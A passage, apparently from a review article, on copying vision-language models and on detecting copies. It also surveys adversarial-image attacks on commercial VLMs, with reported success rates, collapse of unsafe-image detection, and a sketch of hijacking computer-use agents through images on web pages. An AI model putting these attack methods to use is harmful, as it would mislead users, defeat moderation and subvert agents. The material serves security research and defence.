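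Someone copying a commercial VLM can't normally meet these conditions. They don't know the victim's initial weights and can't tell from the victim's answers how its developer trained the connection. The copy might give answers close to the victim's but have very different internal vectors. Even a copy that was close enough could become less useful when the provider trains the victim further.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested particular ways of preparing transferable image jailbreaks, on models much weaker than today's. They don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

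### Why the same answers may not mean the same weaknesses

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal vectors usually can't unless the models arrange those vectors in similar ways. They start with a simple model that gives an image x the score

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the image's internal vector and w is a list of weights. A second model uses the vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation. The rotations cancel, so both models give every image the same score, and any change to the image affects both equally.

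Now suppose the attacker adds a change d directly to the internal vector. The first model's score changes by w · d and the second's by w · (Qd). If Q is random, the vectors have H numbers and d is the change that does the most damage to the first model, the average size of the effect on the second is about

√(2 / (πH))

of the effect on the first. For H = 4,096, that is 1.2%, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction.

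Their experiments mostly fit this account. Among ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, attacks on pixels transferred well, but attacks on internal vectors did not. Attacks on a text model's vectors also failed on independently developed models but worked on fine-tuned versions of the same model. The cosine similarity between the vectors of two fine-tuned versions averaged above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

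Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a VLM much like an attack on its internal vectors, because the connection between the image encoder and the language model turns the image into vectors for the language model. They compared VLMs built from separate encoders and language models, and no two had similar image vectors just after the connection. Text jailbreaks prepared on two of these VLMs did transfer to others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Direct changes to the vectors after the connection also transferred, but a customer of a commercial service can't insert vectors there.

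This explains why a shared encoder wasn't enough in the earlier study. Attacks that use a very good copy could still work, because the VLM still takes pixels as input. By the same mathematics, a copy that gave the victim's answer to every possible image would have the same adversarial images, however different its internal vectors were.

In practice, copies match the victim mainly on images like those in the transfer set. Jagielski and colleagues' copies of a clothing classifier agreed with the victim much less often on adversarial images than on ordinary ones. Agreement on altered images therefore matters more for planning an attack than the usual fidelity score.

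### High success with public encoders

Attacks that make a VLM misdescribe an image have done much better than image jailbreaks. Two studies from 2026 report high success against closed models without training copies of them.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) prepared images on eight public encoders. They used Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, to find the parts of each image where changes were likely to matter most. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared images on only three public versions of CLIP. In both studies, the victim model described the altered image and a separate target image, and a language model scored how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1.

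| | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pixel limit | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Score needed for success | At least 0.3 | Above 0.5 |
| GPT | 93% (GPT-5) | 77.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| Gemini | 81% (3.5 Flash) | 80.9% (3.1) |
| Claude | 64% (Sonnet 4.6) | 81.6% (4.6) |

Nie and colleagues' attacks had an average success rate of 77.1% across ten commercial models. Both results depend heavily on the limit on how much each pixel can change. On six of those models, their success rate fell from 81.4% to 67.3% when the limit was lowered to 12/255, and to 47.7% at 8/255.

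The score needed for success matters as much. The next table shows a second version of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack, which queries the victim itself to find the sensitive parts of the image.

| Pixel limit and score needed | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, at least 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255, at least 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 16/255, at least 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
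| 16/255, at least 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 16/255, at least 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

The lowest threshold seems reasonable. Three people who hadn't seen the automatic verdicts checked 300 of the responses to images from the Qwen3-VL version and judged that 77.7% matched the target, close to the 79.3% that the automatic judge had accepted. But a match could be loose. In the version that queries the victim, GPT-5's descriptions contained or implied at least one of three chosen keywords for 91% of the images, but all three for only 22%.

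Comparing success rates across the two papers is risky. Both tested an earlier method called M-Attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 96% success on GPT-5 and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Nie and colleagues report 29.1% on GPT-5.4 and 42.8% on Claude 4.6. A stricter judge in the second paper could explain its lower GPT figure but not its higher Claude figure, so the model versions and other test details must also matter.

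These results are consistent with the failures of image jailbreaks because the attacks have different aims. To make a VLM call a dog a lorry, the attacker only has to change what the image appears to show. Nie and colleagues found that the late layers of public CLIP encoders are similar to those of the vision encoders in two open VLMs, which may help such changes carry over. A jailbreak also has to stop the language model from refusing, and similarity between vision encoders may help little with that.

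### Whether a copy would add anything

None of these studies trained a copy of a VLM and compared it with a public surrogate in attacks on the same victim. Angell and colleagues came closest, since each student was a public model before distillation, but they worked only with text.

One of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's two versions queries the victim to find sensitive regions, and the other uses Qwen3-VL. Querying the victim raised success by four points on GPT-5 and Gemini and by six on Claude. These gains are uncertain because the test used only 100 images. On Claude, the 95% confidence interval was 54% to 73% without querying the victim and 60% to 78% with it. Both versions used the same surrogates, so the comparison doesn't show how well a copy of the victim would work as a surrogate.

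For small attacks, copying the victim costs more than querying it for each image. The version of the attack that queries the victim uses 121 queries per image, or about $1.21 at one cent each. Querying the victim on a transfer set of 100,000 images to make a copy would cost $1,000, as much as the queries for about 830 attacked images. An attacker who uses only public encoders pays nothing for queries, and the victim's owner sees no activity until the finished image arrives.

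A copy could improve attacks most where those prepared on public encoders work poorly. At a pixel limit of 8/255, for example, none of the methods that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested succeeded on more than 5% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Image jailbreaks leave even more room for improvement, but to help with them, a copy might need to resemble the victim's internals more closely than it can by learning from the victim's answers.

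Copies of embedding models seem more promising for an attacker, because the standard objective can work directly on embeddings. Tang and colleagues' copy of CLIP closely matched the original's embeddings on ordinary images and captions, but they didn't test whether adversarial images prepared on the copy fooled the original. OpenCLIP, the public model they started from, might be a good surrogate without any copying.

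The same problem arises with specialist VLMs built from public models. An attacker who identifies the public model already has a model similar to the victim. For text models, *One Leak Away* (2025) used the internal vectors of a public Llama 2 chat model to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version that wasn't used to train the predictor. Predictions from the deeper layers were right at least about 75% of the time. Copying the victim's remaining differences from the public model could improve an attack, but the public model alone may provide most of the benefit.

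A fair test for VLMs would train two copies of one public model, one on the victim's answers and the other on a different VLM's answers to the same images. Researchers would then prepare attacks on the victim with both copies and the unmodified public model, using the same method, pixel limit and judge. If only the copy trained on the victim's answers produced better attacks than the unmodified model, copying the victim would be the likely reason. Researchers should also compare that copy with a group of public encoders, since attackers already use those.

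### Attacks on screenshots and medical images

A successful attack on a computer-use agent would have to make it click a chosen button, enter chosen text or miss a warning. Getting the agent to wrongly describe a screenshot as something loosely like the target image would be only the first step.

The attacker may also control only part of the screen. A 300 × 250 pixel image on a web page takes up about 7% of a 1,280 × 800 screenshot, whereas the attacks above can alter the entire picture. The image might appear in a different place or at a different size each time, and the agent might notice its mistake in the next screenshot. The success rates for descriptions therefore don't measure how often an attacker could take control of an agent. Still, an attacker who can reach many agents doesn't need a high rate. If one agent in 100 took the wrong action, an image seen by 10,000 agents would cause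 about 100 wrong actions.

Nie and colleagues also tested their altered images on tasks other than description. The images reduced the average accuracy of six commercial models on questions about photographs from 60.7% to 16.1%. The share of unsafe images that models detected fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. A service that relied on either model to moderate images would miss most of the altered ones. More reasoning didn't reliably protect against the description attack, which succeeded on GPT-5.5 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with a high level of it.

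An attacker might want a medical report to omit a collapsed lung or include a disease to support an insurance claim. They would need to alter the scan before it reached the model. A general similarity score would be a poor measure of success, because two reports can be nearly identical except for the one finding that matters. A test would have to count changed diagnoses and check whether a radiologist could still read the altered scan correctly.

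Shen and colleagues' radiology copy would probably be a poor surrogate, because it missed most of what the victim detected. If a copy's report doesn't depend on whether a disease is visible, an attacker can't use its gradients to find which pixels to change so that the victim misses the disease. A public VLM trained on real chest X-rays might be more useful, even if its reports sounded less like the victim's.

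## Limiting copying and proving that it happened

Copying is hard to prevent because a copier gets the same answers as every other customer, so changes that make the answers less useful for copying can also make them less useful to other customers. It is also hard to prove afterwards, because a model trained on those answers contains none of the original's weights. Only a few of the available methods have been tried on VLMs, and most of those test for the use of stolen or published weights.

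### Watching the queries

According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already watch for copying, mostly through request metadata and similar traces. These traces can connect accounts that look harmless individually. For example, if 1,000 accounts each send 100 photographs with the same prompt, together they collect a transfer set of 100,000 examples.

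Honest customers can produce similar patterns. A shop that wants descriptions of 100,000 products also sends many images with one prompt. Suppose a service has a million accounts, and 100 of them belong to copiers. If its monitoring catches 90 of the copiers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 honest accounts, it flags about 1,000 honest accounts, or about 11 for every copier it catches. Asking flagged customers to explain their usage would do less damage than closing their accounts. Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy, because the provider has to inspect or store images that may include medical scans and private documents.

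The owner of a specialist model can use a simpler check and reject images outside the model's specialty. A radiology service that accepted only chest X-rays would reject the everyday photographs that Shen and colleagues sent, and would hardly inconvenience a hospital.

### Withholding probabilities and reasoning

A provider can return the text of an answer without token probabilities, but this makes some customers' work harder. A company that processes receipts, for example, might use the probabilities to pick out doubtful totals for a person to check. Without them, it has to check more receipts or accept more errors. Returning fewer probabilities, rather than none, would probably do little to prevent copying, as Jagielski and colleagues' experiment suggests.

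Hiding the model's reasoning gives a copier less to learn from, but it also prevents customers from checking how the model got a figure from a chart.

When a model's owner hides its reasoning, outsiders find it harder to check an accusation of copying. Rawat and colleagues' test identified the teacher of seven public models when it could use the teacher's reasoning, and of none when it had only the final answers. The owner can still run such a test privately, but everyone else has to trust the result.

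### Altering answers so that they teach less

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the model's choice of words so that a student trained on them performs worse. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, explain the calculation. The owner keeps a proxy, a model that stands in for the unknown student. For each token t that the victim might write next, the method computes

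Δₜ = ∇ log qₜ · ∇L

where qₜ is the proxy's probability for the token, L is the proxy's loss on some task, and both gradients are with respect to the proxy's weights. If Δₜ is positive, a training step that makes t more likely also tends to raise the loss. The service adds a multiple of Δₜ to the token's score before choosing, so it picks harmful tokens more often.

Some of these changes make no difference to the customer. Suppose the model gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "therefore" 0.4, and the method lowers the score of "so" by 1 relative to "therefore". The ratio of their probabilities falls from 1.5 to 1.5/e ≈ 0.55, and "so" now appears 36% of the time. But suppose the model is reading the total on a receipt and gives the correct digit, 8, a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.1. Lowering the score of the 8 by the same amount raises the error rate from 10% to 23%. The owner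 could exempt digits, but those are the outputs that someone copying a receipt reader most wants.

Xu and colleagues expect providers to alter only the requests they suspect of extraction, to avoid making everyone's answers worse. If the monitoring wrongly flagged an honest customer, that customer would get worse answers, perhaps without knowing it.

Noise is easier to add to a classifier's scores. A classifier that gives dog 0.81, wolf 0.12 and fox 0.07 could return 0.74, 0.15 and 0.11 instead. The owner can keep the top label the same, so a customer sorting photographs notices nothing, while the copier learns less about where the boundaries between labels lie. The noise still harms customers who use the scores themselves. If a clinic sends every scan that scores above 0.5 to a specialist, a change from 0.52 to 0.48 means that the scan isn't sent.

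A medical report has much less room for harmless errors. Dropping the "no" from "no pneumothorax" or writing "left lung" instead of "right lung" changes only one word, but either mistake could hurt a patient. The owner could vary only the phrasing, writing "no pleural effusion" in one report and "the pleural spaces are clear" in another, but a copy can learn the same finding from both, because each report must still give the doctor the diagnosis.

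### Planting false knowledge

*Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes planting misleading information for extractors to copy. A planted falsehood makes the copy less reliable, and if it appears in a rival model's output, the owner has some evidence of copying. Mapmakers have used invented streets in the same way.

Honest customers must not receive the false answers. If one ordinary query in 100,000 triggered a false answer, a service that handles 100 million queries a day would mislead customers 1,000 times a day, while a copier who bought 100,000 ordinary answers would collect about one false answer. The method therefore needs either questions that copiers ask far more often than customers do, or monitoring to decide who gets the false answers.

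Such questions may exist for specialist VLMs. A hospital has no reason to send a radiology model a photograph of a mushroom, so invented findings in the reply are unlikely to harm a patient.

### Copied weights and copied answers

Someone can also take a VLM with published weights, fine-tune or compress it, and present it as their own work. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) cites the dispute over two open VLMs, Llama-3-V and MiniCPM-V, as an example. A model made this way keeps much of the original's internal structure. A test that recognises it may miss a model trained only on the original's answers, because that model's weights come from elsewhere.

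Huang and colleagues tested fingerprints designed for text models on vision-language models. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the detection rates are measured at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models.

| Fingerprint | What the auditor needs | AUC, modified versions | Detected | AUC, students trained on answers | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Weights | 0.978 | 86.3% | 0.494 | 0% |
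| REEF | Internal vectors | 0.891 | 68.4% | 0.514 | 0% |
| LLMmap | Replies | 0.773 | 31.9% | 0.500 | 1.8% |
| SEF | Replies | 0.772 | 34.3% | 0.501 | 0% |

An innocent result from HuRef therefore says almost nothing about whether a model learned from another's answers.

### Trigger images for published weights

*Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Parameter Learning Attack (PLA), which uses adversarial images to recognise models built from published weights. The owner picks a question and an answer that doesn't fit it, such as "Detecting copyright." and "ICLR Conference." The owner then changes each pixel value in a photograph by at most 16/255 until the published model gives that answer.

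An ordinary adversarial image usually stops working once someone fine-tunes the model. PLA prepares for this by solving

min over x′, max over Θ′ of L(F_Θ′(x′, q), a)

where x′ is the altered image, q the question, a the chosen answer and Θ′ a working copy of the weights. Each step changes the image to make the answer more likely and the weights to make it less likely. An image that still works at the end depends less on the exact weights.

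Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on six datasets, including questions about paintings and molecules. The triggers produced the chosen answer 55% of the time after LoRA fine-tuning and 52% after full fine-tuning, compared with 3% and 2% for ordinary adversarial images. After LoRA fine-tuning, "Please stop." led to "I'm playing games." 72% of the time, but "Describe the image." led to "I won't tell." only 40% of the time.

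*SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) replaces the odd answer with an ordinary description that carries a watermark. A secret key marks half of the model's vocabulary. The owner has the model describe a photograph while favouring marked tokens, then alters the photograph until the model writes a similar description without being made to favour them. If an unrelated model writes 100 tokens, about 50 should be marked, with a standard deviation of 5 if the tokens are independent. A reply with 65 marked tokens would be three standard deviations above the expected 50.

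Between 31% and 67% of SIF's triggers produced a detectable watermark on fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, and between 43% and 89% did on versions of Qwen2.5-VL. None did on the unrelated models, but this result is weaker than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues set each trigger's threshold high enough that no unrelated model would pass it. If they used the same unrelated models to set the thresholds and to run the test, there was no way for a trigger to produce a false detection.

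Neither method's main tests include a copy trained only on the original model's answers, and there is little reason to expect either method to identify one. The triggers exploit the published weights, and the copier's transfer set doesn't contain replies to them. Image jailbreaks also mostly failed to transfer between separately trained VLMs, even ones that shared an encoder.

A match could also be misleading. If a company turns LLaVA-1.5 into a radiology service and a rival independently starts from LLaVA-1.5 too, a trigger made on the company's model might work on both. PLA makes this more likely because it searches for images that keep working when the weights change. The match would show that the two models have a common ancestor, but the rival might never have used the company's service.

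### AttnPrint and shared language models

Huang and colleagues developed two methods, one for each kind of copy. They tested both on 154 model instances from 19 VLM architectures: 75 public models, 15 pruned models (with some weights or layers removed) and 64 students that they distilled themselves.

AttnPrint, for modified versions, requires access to the suspect's internals. It measures how the words in a prompt draw on the image. In each attention layer, every text token gives some weight to every visual token. AttnPrint treats those weights as a signal running across the image's tokens, splits it into slow and fast variations with a Fourier transform, and keeps the slowest fifth. If Â[n] is what remains at visual token n, the energy for that text token is

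E = Σₙ |Â[n]|²

Averaging over the text tokens and the layer's attention heads gives one number per layer, so a 36-layer model has a fingerprint of 36 numbers. A high correlation between two models' fingerprints suggests that one came from the other. Huang and colleagues expect the slow variations to reflect a model's original training, while fine-tuning and compression mainly disturb the fast ones.

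AttnPrint had an AUC of 0.994 and found 96.4% of modified versions at a 1% false-positive rate. It was also less likely to confuse models that share a language model. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, for example, come from different developers, but both use the Qwen3-8B language model. The table gives similarity scores for pairs of separately trained VLMs whose language models are the same or closely related, so lower is better.

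| Pair | HuRef | LLMmap | REEF | AttnPrint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL3.5-2B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Idefics2-8B, Pixtral-12B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Pixtral-12B, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, Idefics2-8B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

An owner who relied on HuRef or LLMmap could wrongly accuse a company that had only built on the same popular public language model. REEF also distinguishes models that share only this base, but it missed more of the real modified versions.

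The way AttnPrint pairs layers could still cause false matches. Because models may have different numbers of layers, AttnPrint pairs them to minimize the total difference in energy, ignoring their order. Suppose one three-layer model has energies of 1, 5 and 9, and another has 9, 1 and 5. Their correlation is −0.5 in the original order but exactly 1 after pairing. The high detection rate suggests that this seldom happened among the models tested, but the pairing discards the order of the layers, which could help clear an innocent developer.

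### DistillTrace and copied answers

DistillTrace tests whether a suspect model was trained on a teacher's answers. It needs only the suspect's replies and the probabilities that the suspected teacher gives to the words in them, which the teacher's owner can compute. If the suspect learned from the teacher, those probabilities should be unusually high.

For a token to which the teacher gives probability p, the score is log(p / (1 − p)), and a reply's score is the average over its tokens. Easy questions produce high scores for any model, so DistillTrace also collects replies from independent reference models and computes, for each question i,

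Δᵢ = score of the suspect's reply − average score of the reference replies

If the suspect's reply to a question scores 1.6 and four reference replies score 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and 0.7, the suspect scores 0.6 above the reference average. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these differences over 200 questions by size, ignoring sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the suspect were no closer to the teacher than the references, the expected total would be 200 × 201 / 4 = 10,050. A much higher total counts as evidence of distillation.

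The 64 students came from four teachers, four smaller VLMs and four datasets, which covered geometry, image descriptions, problems about tables and web page screenshots. DistillTrace had an AUC of 0.851, far better than the older fingerprints, but at a 1% false-positive rate it detected only 21 of the 64 students (32.8%). When Huang and colleagues changed the settings the students ran under, the detection rate fell to between 10% and 19%. The method also needs questions similar to those the student was trained on, which an owner with logs of the suspected accounts could take from those logs.

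Huang and colleagues estimate that sending 200 queries to a commercial model suspected of being a copy would cost $0.57, so cost is not an obstacle. More queries may not help much, because performance levelled off well before 200.

It's less clear that DistillTrace detects distillation specifically. One student, Gemma 3 4B, was distilled from Gemma 3 12B, and Google's two models probably resembled each other before distillation. The comparison of VLMs with shared language models doesn't include DistillTrace, so we don't know how often it would flag a model that uses the same language model as the teacher but wasn't distilled from it. A good control would be to test each student before distillation, and again after training it on a different teacher's answers to the same questions.

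### Watermarks that survive distillation

A model's owner can make copying easier to detect by marking the model's ordinary answers in advance. For text replies, this means favouring certain words. The best evidence that a model trained on those answers can inherit the mark comes from text-only models.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, designed a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Their method trains three secret experts to favour a secret quarter of the vocabulary. To check a text, the owner runs it through the marked model to find the positions where those experts would have acted, then counts the favoured tokens that follow. If H is that count and μₜ is the probability that the unmarked model would give to favoured tokens at position t, the score is

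Z = (H − Σₜ μₜ) / √(Σₜ μₜ(1 − μₜ))

With 100 such positions and μₜ = 0.25 at each, the expected count is 25. A count of 38 gives Z = 13/4.33 = 3.0.

The researchers then had marked models continue 40,000 text openings and trained a student model on the results. The student was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is not a mixture-of-experts model. The detector flagged 79.2% of the student's texts when the teacher was OLMoE and 81.1% when it was DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For control students trained on unmarked answers, it flagged 1.4% and 1.3%, slightly above the target false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers designed the method for stolen weights, but someone who only bought answers would collect the same marked text.

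These rates apply to single texts, while DistillTrace's 32.8% applies to whole models. If an owner collects 100 texts from a suspect model, a student of the marked model should trigger about 80 flags and an innocent model one or two. That difference is clear unless innocent models happen to favour the same words, and two control students are too few to show how often they do.

The watermark lowered accuracy on standard tests by 0.4 percentage points on average. The loss was larger for programming, at 1.8 points, probably because code often requires one exact token. A VLM that transcribes serial numbers might lose accuracy for the same reason. The watermark is also hard to detect in short replies. The detector identified only about half of marked texts at 100 tokens, and a VLM's answer to a question about a photograph may be a single word.

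Xu and colleagues' antidistillation fingerprinting tries to put the mark where a student will learn it best. A key and the preceding words decide which half of the vocabulary is favoured at each step. If S is the favoured half and L is the total probability that a proxy student gives to it, the method changes the score of token t in proportion to

Δₜ = qₜ(1 − L) if t is in S, and −qₜL otherwise

Suppose the proxy gives "large" a probability of 0.5 and "huge" 0.01, and these are the only favoured words, so L = 0.51. The change is 0.245 for "large" and 0.005 for "huge". An ordinary watermark would raise both equally, which would push the model towards words that sound odd and that the student is unlikely to learn.

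To test a suspect model, the owner measures the average probability g that it gives to favoured tokens in n contexts. An unrelated model should average 0.5, and a conservative p-value is exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²). For g = 0.54, the p-value is 0.04 with 1,000 contexts and about 10⁻¹⁴ with 10,000, so a small preference can become strong evidence if the owner tests enough contexts.

At equal teacher accuracy on school mathematics problems, the method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary watermark. That is still weak support for an accusation of copying. The signal also weakened as the share of marked answers in the student's training data fell, which matters if a provider marks only its answers to suspicious requests.

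### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues' method works without a watermark. It compares a suspect text model with an earlier version of itself to see which teacher's writing the suspect has become better at predicting. The score for each teacher is ℓ_R − ℓ_S, where ℓ_R and ℓ_S are the average losses per token of the earlier version and the suspect on that teacher's text.

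| Text from | Loss, earlier version | Loss, suspect | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Teacher B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In this invented example, the suspect predicts B's text better, but B's text may just be easier to predict. The larger gain points to A.

When the list of candidates included the true teacher, the method identified it for all 19 students that the researchers trained with standard prompts. It also did so for seven public models, six of which DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was harder, because the method then needs a threshold for how far ahead the leading candidate must be. Rawat and colleagues tested this by removing the true teacher from the list and checking whether the method named another candidate as the teacher.

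| Students and threshold | True teacher present, detected | True teacher removed, another accused |
|---|---|---|
| 19 students, threshold set on others with the same teachers | 13 | 0 |
| 19 students, threshold set without their teacher | 13 | 5 |
| 7 public models, threshold set on the other six | 6 | 0 |

The middle row applies to an owner who investigates an unfamiliar rival. There, the method identified the wrong teacher in 5 of 19 cases. It also detected only one of the seven students trained on answers from Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out long reasoning.

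The method needs token probabilities from both the suspect model and a suitable earlier version, so it is most useful for model families with published weights. For example, it could compare Kimi K3 with Kimi K2.5. But if K2.5 had already learned from the same teacher, the gain would be smaller and the test could miss the copying. A version for VLMs would also need to give both models the images, and nobody seems to have tried that.

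### How an innocent model gets accused

Suppose a model's owner applies a test with a 1% false-positive rate to 200 other models, none of which learned from the owner's model. On average, the test will flag two of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Now add one real copy and assume the test detects 33% of copies, as DistillTrace did. A flagged model is then about six times as likely to be a false positive as a real copy.

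The owner could use a stricter threshold, but keeping the chance of any false flag among the 200 models to about 5% requires a false-positive rate of 0.025% per model. Verifying that rate would take thousands of unrelated models, and there aren't that many. Even a test that flags none of 100 unrelated models could still have a false-positive rate of 3%. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since if one popular language model triggers the test by mistake, the test may flag every VLM built on it.

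A tiny p-value doesn't prove secret distillation either. Rawat and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusual Unicode characters, and that students trained on o1's answers predict o1's text better with those characters than without them. The gap was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four known students. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, which they had included as a comparison model presumed not to be a student, it was 0.037, with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Chance can't plausibly explain that, but many things other than secret distillation could. Rawat and colleagues treat the signal as evidence that isn't sufficient on its own.

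### Answers that are already public

The Gemma result may have arisen because Google's training data included text that other people had obtained from o1. Users post chatbot conversations online, and researchers publish datasets of chatbot answers, such as LLaVA and ShareGPT4V, which were built with OpenAI's models. A VLM trained on these datasets may resemble OpenAI's models even if its developer never queried them.

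A sensitive test makes this problem worse. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the true teacher ranked first after the student had trained on only 32 of its answers. Those 32 were all of the student's new training data, so the same number scattered through a huge web collection would leave a much fainter trace. Still, an owner can't tell from a positive result whether a rival bought millions of answers or downloaded a public dataset.

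The traces can also pass through several models. When Rawat and colleagues compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B with its preview version, they found that the most likely teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which was released between the two. When they tested R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked among the most likely teachers. They call these results preliminary. If they are right, a test for o1's traces might flag QwQ-32B even if Alibaba had never queried o1.

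An owner could rule out some of these explanations by marking the answers it sends to each suspected account with a key it uses for no other account. If a rival model later favoured that key's words, older public text could not be the cause. The remaining innocent explanation would be that the account's holder had published the answers or passed them on. The signal would survive only if the rival's training data contained enough marked answers.
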